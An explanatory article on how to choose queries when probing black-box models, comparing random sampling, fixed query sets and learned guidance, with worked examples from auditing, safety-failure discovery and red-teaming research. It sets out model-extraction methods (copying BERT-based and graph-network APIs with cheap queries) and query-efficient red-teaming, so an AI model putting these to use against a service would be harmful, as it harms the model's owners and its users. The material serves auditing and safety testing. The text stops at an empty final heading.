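# Learned guidance versus random sampling for choosing queries to black-box models

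## Terms, goals and the basic loop of black-box probing

Black-box probing is the study of a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without seeing its weights, code or training data. Companies that sell access to large models commonly allow only this, and often charge per query or set a daily limit. The prober must repeatedly decide what to send next. They can draw inputs at random, work through a list fixed in advance, or train a small model on the answers so far and let it pick, or even write, the next input. Whether this kind of guidance is worth the extra effort depends a good deal on what the prober is trying to find out.

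The model being probed is called the *target model*. Some attackers probe it to get a copy without paying to train one. Auditors probe it too, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) groups them by who appoints them: internal auditors come from inside the organisation, external auditors work for it under contract, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, are not paid by it. Developers also probe their own models as black boxes, because a test that needs only inputs and outputs still works after the model's internals change.

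*Black-box access* is the ability to choose a model's inputs and read its outputs, and nothing more. Cen and Alur compare it to the ordinary use of ChatGPT. The typical case in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) is an outside regulator who arrives after an incident. Usage varies when an interface returns probabilities along with the answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts sampling probabilities as "grey-box" access, a partial view of the inner workings. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of model stealing by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), calls a model a black box whenever outsiders can get only its outputs. The wider usage is more convenient for comparing ways of choosing queries, because the prober can use whatever the interface returns.

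The *query budget* is the number of inputs the prober may send. Oliynyk and colleagues give the example of an interface that allows 1,000 free queries a day, where an attacker with no money needs three days to collect 3,000 answers. For auditors and testers, the expense often comes from judging the answers. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on testing generative models, points out that judging an output may take a human rater or a second, costly language model, and that a full evaluation across several models can cost thousands of dollars. In that case judgements are scarcer than queries, but the prober still has to choose a limited number of inputs.

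### What an answer reveals

A bare label reveals the least, and a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) covers the extreme case of a linear classifier that returns only a sign. The sign shows which side of the boundary the input is on, but not how far it is from the boundary.

Scores show how close an input is to the point where the decision flips. Two loan applications may both come back "reject", one with a probability of 0.51 and the other with 0.98, and only the first is near that point. For simple models, scores can reveal much more. In logistic regression, a standard classifier that adds up weighted features, the returned probability p satisfies log(p/(1−p)) = w·x + b, where x is the input and w and b are the hidden parameters. Each exact score therefore gives one linear equation in the d +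 1 unknowns, which are the d weights and b. Rounding the scores makes these equations approximate.

Free text carries more information than either, but the prober has to turn it into something countable. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a classifier that takes the prompt and the reply and returns a number between −1 and 1, and it counts anything above zero as an offensive output. A "failure" is then whatever the classifier scores as one, so a search for high scores can collect the classifier's mistakes along with the target's. A language model also usually samples its replies, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and pass on the next.

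### Three goals, three kinds of useful query

Much of the theory comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the algorithm picks the examples that a human should label. In black-box probing, the target model replaces the human labeller. Active learning is mostly used to train an accurate classifier, but probers often have other goals. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) takes two of these other goals and defines a utility function for each, which measures how well a set of answers serves that goal.

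Copying is the goal closest to the classical problem. The prober trains a *copy* on the target's answers to reproduce its behaviour, which researchers call model stealing or model extraction. The usual measure is *fidelity*, the share of test inputs on which copy and target give the same answer. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a faithful copy repeats the target's errors. A query is useful if its answer changes the copy. If the copy already predicts the answer correctly and with near certainty, the query adds almost nothing. A standard rule, uncertainty sampling, therefore picks the input x for which the copy's predicted probability of a "yes" is closest to one half. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) define the aim more generally as choosing, from all query sets Q of at most B inputs, the one that maximises I(Q; M), the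 information that the queries yield about the target M.

For finding failures, Garnett and colleagues propose using the number of hits as the utility. With one query left, the best choice is the input most likely to fail, because no later query could use anything else the prober learned. But a plain count also rewards a prober for sending a hundred paraphrases of one bad prompt. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes a similar problem in testing autonomous machines, where failure searches tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. So the useful query is one likely to fail in a new way. Lee and colleagues favor such queries by subtracting a penalty from a candidate's predicted score when its wording overlaps heavily with failures already found.

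The goal of measuring is to estimate a number, such as how often the target fails or how much more often it fails for one group of users than for another. Garnett and colleagues define the utility of measuring as the negative of the variance that remains in the estimate, so the most useful query is the one expected to shrink the error most. A pass is worth as much as a failure, because a query's value depends on whether its input resembles many others whose answers are still unknown. Guided queries no longer form a fair sample, so the prober cannot just report the failure rate among them.

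Whether to send a prompt with an estimated 97% chance of making the model fail depends on the prober's goal. Someone looking for failures would send it immediately, unless it duplicates an earlier find. Someone building a copy of the model would skip it because the answer is almost certain. Someone measuring the failure rate would probably skip it too if it represents few other prompts, since even an unexpected result would barely change the estimate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) similarly distinguishes searching for any failure, or for the most likely one, from estimating the probability of failure.

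### The loop

The procedure itself hardly changes from one goal to another:

1. Assemble candidate inputs. A stock of them is a *query pool*: benchmark questions, logged user messages, or prompts that a language model has produced in bulk.
2. Choose one candidate, or a batch.
3. Send it to the target and record the answer.
4. Score the answer, by reading off a label or by running a classifier or a human judge over the text.
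5. Update a *surrogate*, a model that the prober trains to predict the target's answers or failures.
6. Apply an *acquisition rule*, the formula that turns the surrogate's predictions into a choice, and go back to step 3.

Random sampling stops after step 4 and starts again, drawing each query from a stated distribution regardless of earlier answers. A fixed query set, such as a benchmark, is chosen in full before the first answer arrives. Learned guidance completes the whole loop. Lee and colleagues criticize earlier testers for sending all their test cases "in a brute-force manner", meaning without steps 5 and 6.

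The surrogate usually takes much less compute to run than the target. Both they and Huang and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns two numbers for every input x: a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is large for inputs unlike any tried so far. Many papers on model stealing, including *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), use "surrogate" to mean the stolen copy, which is the goal of the attack. Here it means a model used to choose queries, although in copying, one model often does both jobs.

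The acquisition rule depends on the prober's goal. Huang and colleagues use two rules with the same surrogate, one for estimating average performance and one for finding failures. The estimating rule chooses queries by how much they reduce variance. In a Gaussian process with fixed parameters, that reduction depends on which inputs the prober has tried and not on the target's answers, so the prober can choose a batch of queries in advance. At that stage, the surrogate's predictions are based on earlier evaluations of other models. The distinction between a fixed query set and learned guidance is therefore less sharp than the definitions suggest.

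A surrogate can't guide queries until it has data, so most schemes begin with *warm-up queries*, which the prober chooses without guidance, typically at random. Though few, these queries can affect the final result. *Two faces of active learning*, by Dasgupta, describes data in four clusters along a line, with 45% of the points in each outer cluster and 5% in each inner one. The task is to find the cut-off that best separates two labels. A small random start will probably miss both inner clusters. If the algorithm then always queries next to its current boundary, it can keep querying one inner cluster and never query the other, whose label it has wrongly inferred from neighbouring points. Its error then stays at 5% however many queries it makes, although 2.5% was possible.

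Everything so far assumes a pool of existing queries. The alternative is to write new ones, which active-learning researchers call query synthesis. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2009) describes an early attempt in which an algorithm generated images of handwritten characters for people to label, but many of the images contained no recognisable character. A target model, by contrast, will answer even gibberish, but its answer may reveal little about how it behaves with real users. Some methods alter queries from the pool, as Lee and colleagues do by swapping words. Others have a language model write the queries, an approach known as red teaming with language models. In this approach, a *reward model* scores outputs or queries, and the scores are used to train or steer the language model that writes the queries.

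### Exploration and exploitation

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 prompts, 100 on each of ten topics, and 50 of them make the target fail. Medicine doses account for 41 of the failures, and each of the other nine topics has one. The *base rate*, the share of the pool that shows the behaviour, is 5%. The prober can make only 100 queries and does not know where the failures are. Random sampling will find about five of them.

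A guided prober might spend 20 warm-up queries, two per topic. There is about a 65% chance that at least one of the two dosing prompts fails. If the prober then spends the remaining 80 queries on dosing, about 33 of them will fail. Using earlier answers to choose queries in this way is called exploitation. *Lift* is the hit rate among guided queries divided by the hit rate of random queries from the same pool, and here it is about eight. A fair account also counts the warm-up queries, which lowers the lift to just under seven. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses an equivalent measure. It ranks a set of prompts, tests the top tenth, and compares the share of all failures found with the 10% that random selection would find. Written queries are not drawn from a pool, so a claim of lift for a query writer needs another baseline, such as the same writer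 before training.

In the remaining 35% of cases, both dosing prompts pass. A prober who only exploits then has no failure to follow up or, worse, has hit one of the scattered failures and uses up the query budget on a topic that contains no more. Exploration means sending queries where the surrogate is unsure, even if the predicted failure rate there is low. Because two passes happen this often, they are weak evidence that dosing has few failures, and a prober who explores will come back to it.

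Exploration also matters when the first search succeeds. The guided prober above finds about 34 failures, more than random sampling does, but nearly all are about doses. Random sampling finds at least one failure in about 1.9 topics on average, compared with about 1.2 for the successful guided run.

In principle, the best amount of exploration can be calculated exactly. Garnett and colleagues give a small example with two queries and three items. Two of the items are linked, so they either both fail or both pass, and the third is independent and somewhat likelier to fail. If each linked item has a 30% chance of failing and the independent item has a 40% chance, the greedy choice is to test the independent item first and then a linked one, which finds 0.7 failures on average. Starting with a linked item finds 0.88, because if it fails, the other is certain to fail too, and if it passes, the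 independent item can still be tested. They also prove that, on specially constructed pools, planning further ahead can beat planning less far ahead by an arbitrarily large factor. However, the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps, so practical rules use a bonus for uncertainty instead. For instance, Huang and colleagues treat an input as a possible failure when μ(x) + βσ(x) reaches a set threshold, so a larger β keeps more untested inputs under consideration.

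## Random sampling and fixed query sets

Any guided method has to beat random sampling. Suppose the prober draws each query independently from the same distribution, and let p be the base rate, the probability that a query produces a failure. Let E be the expected number of queries up to and including the first failure. The prober always makes at least one query. With probability 1 − p that query passes, and the expected number of further queries is still E, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. The first failure takes 20 queries on average at a base rate of 5%, and 10,000 at a base rate of one in 10,000.

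Luck varies a lot around that average. The chance that n queries in a row all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a base rate of 1% the average wait is 100 queries, but 37% of probers will have seen no failure by then, and about 5% will still have seen none after 300. Anyone who wants to be 95% sure of at least one failure therefore needs about 3/p queries, three times the average wait. (Drawing from a finite pool without repeats shortens the wait slightly. With N prompts of which K fail, it is (N + 1)/(K + 1), or 19.6 queries for a pool of 1,000 with 50 failures.)

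### What a clean run proves

A prober who has seen no failures can also use the same formula in reverse to find how high the failure rate could still be. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, note that the textbook confidence interval breaks down when the count is zero. That interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With no failures, the rate and the standard error are both zero, so the interval contains only zero, as if the target could never fail.

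If n random queries produce no failure, the prober can bound the failure rate p by finding the value at which such a run would have only a 5% chance, which means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 random queries with no failure, the prober can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1% (the exact bound is 0.994%). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. At n = 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact calculation gives 9.5%.

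Even with a 1% bound on the failure rate, a service that handles a million conversations a day could fail in nearly 10,000 of them. The bound also requires independent queries, and 300 paraphrases of ten questions provide little more information than ten queries.

Combining several such bounds gives an overall bound that is too cautious. Suppose a prober sends 30 queries on each of ten equally common topics and sees no failures. The rule gives a bound of 10% for each topic, and averaging those bounds gives 10% overall, although the 300 queries together support a bound of 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about this problem and adds that comparisons between risks can become incoherent if some figures are rule-of-three bounds and others are ordinary estimates.

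### Random from which distribution?

These results hold only for the distribution the queries came from. A target might fail on 5% of a benchmark of trick questions and on 0.01% of its users' messages, and both would be correct base rates. A run without failures on one therefore can't be used to estimate the failure rate on the other.

Papers on copying models use "random" for very different sources of queries. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) tested several of them. To copy an image classifier for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), it used random pixels and real photographs from other datasets. To copy a text classifier for MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), it used strings of random letters, strings of random real words, and sentences from Wikipedia. With as many queries as the target had training examples, random pixels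 and random letters produced much worse copies than the other sources.

Their explanation is that random words come from a fairly small dictionary, much of which also appears in the real task, so the target responds to them much as it does to real text. Random pixels have no such overlap with photographs. Earlier attempts to copy deep image networks with noise often failed because the target gave nearly every noise input the same label, so the labels contained almost no information about the boundaries between categories.

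Shafran and colleagues also tried to measure how often random queries resemble familiar inputs, counting a query as familiar if the target was more than 90% confident in its answer. By that test, 59% of random images and 45% of random texts were familiar. When they rescaled the target's probabilities to make it less confident, the shares fell to 0.00001% and 0.01%. By the 1/p formula, a prober would then need ten million random images to get one familiar input. But the size of the drop suggests that confidence is a poor measure of familiarity, and the test with rescaled probabilities also rejected 16% of genuine test images and 33% of genuine test sentences.

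Their result on access to real data is firmer. An attacker who queried the target with only a random tenth of its own training examples got a copy with 77.9% accuracy on MNLI, against 83.6% for the target. They conclude that access to such data matters more than how the queries are chosen. Most attackers have to use something in between, such as the ImageNet photographs that the Knockoff Nets attack can draw at random. Oliynyk and colleagues compare sources of this kind.

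### Copying BERT with nonsense

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) got surprisingly good results using random text as queries. Their targets were built on BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before and that developers adapted to single tasks with some further training. The attacker also started from the public BERT but had none of the target's training data. The attacker generated all the queries in advance, sent them to the target, and trained a copy on the answers.

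Some queries were nonsense strings of words from a Wikipedia vocabulary, and others used real Wikipedia sentences or paragraphs. For tasks with two-part inputs, the attacker also needed a simple rule to connect the parts. For MNLI, the second sentence was the first with three words replaced at random. For question answering, the question was a jumble of words from the passage.

| Task | Queries | Target | Copy from word strings | Copy from Wikipedia text |
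|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence (SST2) | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 87,599 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions on a passage (BoolQ) | 9,427 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% |

The scores are accuracies on real test inputs, except for SQuAD, where F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer. Copies trained on word strings had a fidelity of 92.8% on sentiment and 80.4% on MNLI. Krishna and colleagues estimated that the queries cost about $62 for sentiment and $388 for MNLI. On BoolQ, even the copy trained with Wikipedia text did only slightly better than always giving the more common answer, which would have scored 62.1%. Using 50 times as many queries raised the copy's accuracy to 72.7%.

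The source of the queries mattered most when there were few of them. With a tenth of the original number of sentiment queries, word strings gave 75.9% accuracy and Wikipedia text gave 89.6%. With ten times the original number, they gave 90.1% and 91.4%.

Much of the success came from the attacker's pretrained model. When Krishna and colleagues trained a question-answering network from scratch, it scored 70.3 with real questions labelled by the target as training data, but only 43.2 with word strings. So the nonsense could teach the task to a model that already represented English well, but it could not replace pretraining. In *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues found that pretraining played the same role across languages. They sent gibberish to a target that worked in one language and trained a multilingual model on the answers. The copy did far better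 than the target in several other languages.

Some nonsense queries were more useful than others. Krishna and colleagues trained five versions of the SQuAD target that differed only in their random seed. The versions' answers had an agreement score of 90.4 on real questions but only 41.2 on word strings. Copies trained on the strings where the versions agreed were much better than copies trained on the same number of random strings. This suggests that a selection method could improve on random sampling, but an attacker with one target cannot compute the agreement. The researchers' own early attempts at active learning had limited success.

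These targets were classifiers from 2019, and each copy had to learn only one task. The results give little reason to expect that querying with random words would be enough to copy a current language model that writes open-ended text.

### Spreading queries over the pool

A prober with a large pool and a small query budget can often improve on random sampling by choosing queries that cover the pool, which requires no answers from the target. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested this on graph neural networks in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*. These networks make predictions about linked items, such as the topic of a paper in a citation network. Their attacker has unlabelled data from the same source as the target's training data and receives only a label for each query.

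The attacker first runs every item through an encoder, a network that turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar items lie close together. This step requires no queries to the target. The attacker trains the encoder on the unlabelled data for three small citation graphs and leaves its weights random for five other datasets. A standard algorithm called k-means then divides the embeddings into as many clusters as there are queries, reducing the distance between items and the centre of their cluster. The attacker queries the item nearest each centre and uses the answers to train a small classifier on top of the encoder.

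With 100 queries, this selection raised fidelity by 2.0 to 5.7 percentage points over random queries on the five larger datasets. On Reddit posts, for example, it rose from 77.0% to 82.7%. With only 10 queries on the small graphs, the gains varied widely. In one pairing of target and copy on the Cora citation graph, fidelity rose from 56.3% to 69.6%. In another pairing, on Pubmed, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.0%, well within the six- or seven-point spread across the three runs.

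Podhajski and colleagues tested budgets from 5 to 500 queries and report that selection helps most when the budget is small. They also counted how many of the categories in a computer-science dataset had at least one query. Selection covered more categories than random sampling at small budgets, and the two methods converged on full coverage as the budget grew, though equal coverage does not guarantee equally good copies of the model.

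Random sampling catches up with learned guidance as the query budget grows because it becomes less likely to miss a category. A category that makes up a share s of the pool goes unqueried with probability (1 − s)ⁿ after n random queries. For a category with 2% of the items, that probability is 82% after 10 queries, 13% after 100 and almost zero after 500. Once the budget is several times 1/s for the smallest category that matters, learned guidance can add little coverage.

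The paper's main result is 91% accuracy on a dataset of physics papers with 100 queries, where an earlier method needed about 5,000. Choosing queries well accounts for only part of this result, since the same encoder reached 86.0% with random queries, and a copy whose whole network was trained on random queries reached 89.9%.

Plausible rules for choosing queries, including ones that spread them out, can do much worse than random sampling. Farthest-first selection, which repeatedly picks the item farthest from everything chosen so far, scored 77.0% on the physics data and 54.5% on the computer-science data, while random queries scored 86.0% and 74.2%. This is probably because farthest-first selection picks outliers, whereas the centres found by k-means tend to lie where there is a lot of data. Entropy sampling, a version of uncertainty sampling, did even worse on the physics data, at 56.4%.

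### Why some fixed sets separate models better

Fixed query sets also help identify what kind of model is behind an interface. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, consider an auditor who wants to know whether a model has some hidden property, such as sensitive topics in its training data. The auditor has other models for which the answer is known, and sends the same queries to all of them. The auditor then turns the replies into embeddings and trains a classifier on the distances between models.

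Some queries help much more than others. To formalise this, Helm and colleagues write the squared distance between the replies of two models f and f′ to a query q as a sum:

d²(f, f′; q) = α₁(q)φ₁(f, f′) + … + αᵣ(q)φᵣ(f, f′)

This is called the *discriminative factorization*. Each of the r terms is a direction in which models can differ. The factor φ measures how far apart the two models are in that direction, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the query reveals that difference. For detecting political training data, a question about elections might have a high α, while a question about square roots might have an α near zero.

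Let ρ be the share of queries for which α is zero in a given direction. The chance that m random queries all miss that direction is ρᵐ, the formula for a clean run with ρ in place of 1 − p. With r directions, the chance that all the queries miss at least one of them is at most rρᵐ, where ρ is now the largest share for any direction. Apart from an extra term that shrinks as the number of labelled models grows, rρᵐ also bounds the probability that even the best classifier does no better than guessing, and it falls exponentially with the query budget. To keep this probability below δ, with half of δ reserved for the extra term, the auditor needs m = ln(δ/(2r))/ln ρ queries, rounded up. With one direction, ρ = 0.69 and δ = 5%, that is 10 queries.

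More queries cannot make up for too few labelled models. In a simulation with ten directions and 100 labelled models, the classifier failed about half the time at every query budget, because the labelled models could cover at most 100 of the 1,024 possible types.

Helm and colleagues then tried the method on three auditing tasks:

- **Training data:** 100 versions of a small Qwen model, half of them fine-tuned on data that included questions about politics and government.
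- **Hidden instructions:** 100 configurations of a Mistral model, half of which had an instruction to prefer natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice.
- **Document access:** 120 chatbots for a fictional company, half of which could also retrieve restricted finance or personnel files.

Each task had a pool of 200 queries, half written to bring out the difference and half on unrelated matters. The selection method did not use those labels. It put the distances between models in a table with one row per query and estimated α for each query with a singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a table. It then split the queries into a high-α group and a low-α group. A single direction dominated the decomposition in all three tasks.

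At every budget, queries from the high group gave an error no larger than queries drawn from the whole pool, which did no worse than queries from the low group. The advantage was largest for document access, where the high group brought the error close to zero with 10 queries, while the low group was still above 10% with about 20. But the estimated groups matched the designed ones only roughly, with a balanced accuracy of about 70%. With one of the four embedding models tested, the match was no better than chance for hidden instructions. Sets built by someone who knew which queries were relevant did better than the estimated groups on all three tasks. α was rarely exactly zero, so even the supposedly unrelated queries allowed better-than-chance classification.

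The selection uses no answers from the model under audit, so the auditor can settle the whole list beforehand. But if 100 labelled models answer 200 queries each, the auditor has to collect 20,000 answers before the audit begins. That makes sense if the auditor will reuse the list on many models, and much less if there is only one to check.

### What unguided queries are good for

The main advantage of random sampling is that its failure rate needs no correction. If p is the pool's failure rate, the share of failures among n random queries has an expected value of p, even if the prober doesn't know where the failures are. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 1.1 percentage points when p is 5% and n is 400. Guided samples and sets built by clustering need reweighting before they give a fair estimate. A k-means set contains one query for a cluster of 900 prompts and one for a cluster of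 ten, so its raw failure rate can be far from the pool's.

A prober can also send 300 unguided queries in parallel and judge the replies in any order. A guided prober who sends the same number in batches of ten needs 30 rounds, and in each round has to wait for the target and then for the judge. If human raters do the judging, that can turn an afternoon's work into weeks.

A fixed query set is easy to repeat. When a developer sends the same list to two versions of a model, any difference in the results comes from the models or from randomness in their replies, not from one version getting harder questions. Guided queries depend on earlier answers, so two versions would soon receive different queries. The method of Helm and colleagues needs a fixed set because it compares replies to identical queries. However, developers can train on a published list, and good results on it may then no longer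 reflect how the model behaves elsewhere. Drawing a fresh random sample from a private pool avoids this problem but adds some extra noise to the comparison.

Finally, random sampling needs no surrogate, which avoids the risk that a bad one will steer the search away from a whole region, as happens in Dasgupta's four-cluster example. The answers also remain useful if the question changes. A prober who collected 1,000 random replies to look for offensive language can score the same replies for medical errors, whereas a search guided towards offensive replies will have skipped most of the medical questions.

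## A small classifier trained on the prober's own queries

A batch of judged replies shows a prober which kinds of query fail, as well as the overall failure rate. After sending 500 random prompts, the prober can train a small classifier on the results, use it to rate unsent prompts, and send those it rates most likely to fail. The classifier runs on the prober's own computer, so rating 100,000 candidates uses none of the query budget.

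### From answers to predictions

A judge labels each reply to the warm-up queries 1 for a failure or 0 for a pass, or scores it on a continuous scale. The prober then has a short list of queries with known outcomes and a much longer list whose outcomes are unknown.

A classifier needs numerical input, so the prober describes each query by a set of numbers called *features*. An embedding supplies several hundred or more. Text statistics, such as length, reading difficulty or the number of negations, record aspects of form that an embedding may not capture well. Other features describe the query's neighbours, such as the distance to the nearest ones. The prober must be able to compute every feature before sending the query, so the target's reply can't be one.

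The simplest predictor scores a candidate prompt by the fraction of its nearest labelled prompts that failed. If 6 of the nearest 20 failed, the score is 0.3. This needs no training, but it works only if prompts close together in the embedding tend to have the same outcome.

Boosted decision trees can use many features at once. The model starts from a constant and adds up the outputs of many small trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether the prompt has more than 40 words, and raises or lowers the prediction according to the results. The training algorithm builds each new tree to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the sum s into a probability.

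A Gaussian process revises both its predicted scores and their standard deviations after every answer. Suppose that before any data it expects every query to score m, with a standard deviation of s, and that the first answer has a score of y. For another query whose similarity to the first is ρ, between 0 and 1, the prediction becomes

μ = m + ρ(y − m), with standard deviation σ = s√(1 − ρ²),

if the scores contain no noise. Take a judge that scores replies from −1 to 1 and counts anything above zero as a failure, and let m be −0.5 and s be 0.5. If the first prompt scores 0.7, a prompt with a similarity of 0.8 now has a predicted score of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.3. An unrelated prompt stays at −0.5 and 0.5. With more answers, the process weighs them all together, and the computing time grows with the cube of their number.

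### Choosing the next query

The most direct acquisition rule picks the untried query with the highest predicted chance of failure:

next query = the x that maximises p̂(x)

Here p̂(x) is the classifier's probability for x. With a Gaussian process, a prober can use the predicted score μ(x) instead. This rule only exploits. To explore as well, the prober can add a bonus for uncertainty, which gives the *upper confidence bound*:

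UCB(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x)

*Expected improvement* asks by how much a query is likely to beat a reference score f⁺, and counts a query that falls short as zero rather than as a loss. For a Gaussian process, it has an exact formula:

EI(x) = (μ(x) − f⁺)Φ(z) + σ(x)φ(z), where z = (μ(x) − f⁺)/σ(x)

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ is the height of the bell curve at z.

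These rules can disagree. Let f⁺ be zero, the failure threshold. Prompt A has a predicted score of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and prompt B has a predicted score of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A has an 84% chance of causing a failure and B has a 42% chance, so the direct rule picks A. Expected improvement is higher for B (0.153) than for A (0.108) because B might score far above zero, so that rule picks B. The upper confidence bound picks A if β is below 0.5 and B if it is above. A is the right choice for the last query, but earlier in the search the prober may learn more from B.

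Engineers developed expected improvement to find a single best input, and its reference score, f⁺, is normally the highest score so far. That reference works poorly for collecting failures, because once one reply has scored 0.95, a new failure scoring 0.6 counts as no improvement. Lee and colleagues therefore cap past scores at zero when they compute f⁺, so that one extreme failure doesn't prevent ordinary ones from counting as improvements.

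To avoid near-copies of known failures, Lee and colleagues subtract their diversity penalty, so the predicted score becomes

μ(x) − λg(x),

where g(x) measures how much x resembles the failures found so far and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.5, a near-copy with a predicted score of 0.6 and a resemblance of 0.9 drops to 0.15. A less familiar prompt with a predicted score of 0.3 and a resemblance of 0.2 drops only to 0.2, and goes first. The penalty leaves σ(x) unchanged, because the prober can calculate g(x) exactly.

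### Ranking prompts that have not failed yet

A prompt can pass several times and still be dangerous. A prompt that fails in 1% of replies has a 95% chance of passing five times in a row, but a 78% chance of failing at least once in 150 replies. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Keita and Akin Broadwater, September 2026) tested whether a classifier could pick out such prompts from those that had passed every time.

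Broadwater and Broadwater tested two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark built from risks named in regulations and company policies. In a shallow run, each model answered every prompt five times. A separate deep run collected 150 answers to every prompt and was used as the ground truth. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. They call a prompt unresolved if none of its five shallow replies failed, and they call an unresolved prompt a hidden failure if at least one of its 150 deep replies failed.

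Qwen's share of unsafe replies was almost the same in both runs, at 7.50% and 7.54%, so five replies per prompt were enough to measure the average. However, the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554, so five replies were far too few to identify the dangerous prompts. Of the 4,923 unresolved prompts, 790 (16.0%) turned out to be hidden failures.

The classifier was XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, with 120 trees, each at most three splits deep. It used 1,059 features per prompt: 1,024 from an embedding and 35 text statistics. Each of a prompt's five shallow replies was a separate training example, so a prompt that failed three times in five counted as riskier than one that failed once. Broadwater and Broadwater divided the prompts into five parts, trained on four and scored the fifth, in rotation. They kept prompts with the same intent in the same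 part so that the classifier couldn't score well just by having trained on a rewording of the same prompt.

They then ranked the unresolved prompts and looked up the top tenth in the deep run. Qwen had 4,923 unresolved prompts, of which 790 were hidden failures, so a random tenth (493 prompts) would have contained about 79. The top tenth contained 201, a lift of 2.54 (95% interval 2.30 to 2.81). A prober choosing at random would have had to follow up about 1,250 prompts to find that many. A perfect ranking would have filled all 493 places with hidden failures, for a lift of 6.2.

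| Ranking | Qwen: hidden failures in 493 | Lift | Gemma: hidden failures in 561 | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (expected) | 79 | 1.00 | 21 | 1.00 |
| XGBoost, embedding and text statistics | 201 | 2.54 | 40 | 1.87 |
| XGBoost, all 1,819 features | 198 | 2.50 | 44 | 2.06 |
| Average similarity to the five nearest failures | 190 | 2.40 | 36 | 1.68 |
| Share of failures among 20 neighbours | 183 | 2.31 | 39 | 1.82 |
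| Logistic regression, embedding and text statistics | 129 | 1.63 | 33 | 1.54 |
| Longest prompts first | 65 | 0.82 | 35 | 1.64 |
| Shortest prompts first | 45 | 0.57 | 6 | 0.28 |

The similarity rankings did nearly as well as XGBoost. For Qwen, the better of them found 11 fewer hidden failures than XGBoost, and for Gemma, ranking by the share of failures among 20 neighbours found one fewer. Broadwater and Broadwater did not test whether such differences could be due to chance. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from failing prompts lying near each other in the embedding, which a prober can exploit without training anything. Logistic regression used the same features as XGBoost but did much worse than the neighbour rankings, probably because it can only add up weighted features and can't isolate separate pockets of failures.

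A rule of thumb about prompt length that works on one model can fail on another. For Gemma, longer prompts were riskier. For Qwen, testing the longest prompts first did worse than choosing at random, and so did testing the shortest first, which means that the hidden failures were mostly among prompts of middling length.

Gemma's results are weaker overall. It had failed on only 84 prompts in the shallow run, so the classifier had far fewer failures to learn from. Gemma's interval runs from 1.34 to 2.36. The larger feature set, which adds benchmark categories and measures of how prompts relate to one another, looks better for Gemma but not for Qwen. Broadwater and Broadwater treat comparisons between feature sets as exploratory because they cannot show that they chose one before seeing the deep results.

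They also ranked the prompts only once, so the experiment doesn't show what they would gain by adding the deep results to the training data, refitting the classifier and ranking again. Following up the top tenth missed 589 of Qwen's 790 hidden failures, so a low rank is poor evidence that a prompt is safe. The shallow run used 28,470 replies, and following up the top tenth needed another 73,950. The method saves replies overall only if the second stage saves more than the shallow run used.

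The judge is the weakest part of the evidence. One of the two researchers scored 200 replies without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80%. Of the replies the judge had flagged, the researcher also counted 81% as failures. Such errors matter more because one bad reply out of 150 is enough to mark a prompt as a failure. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would mark about 14% of perfectly safe prompts as hidden failures, close to the 16% found for Qwen. The same judge labelled both runs, so a classifier that had learned the judge's mistakes would be scored as correct for predicting them.

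### Repeating the loop

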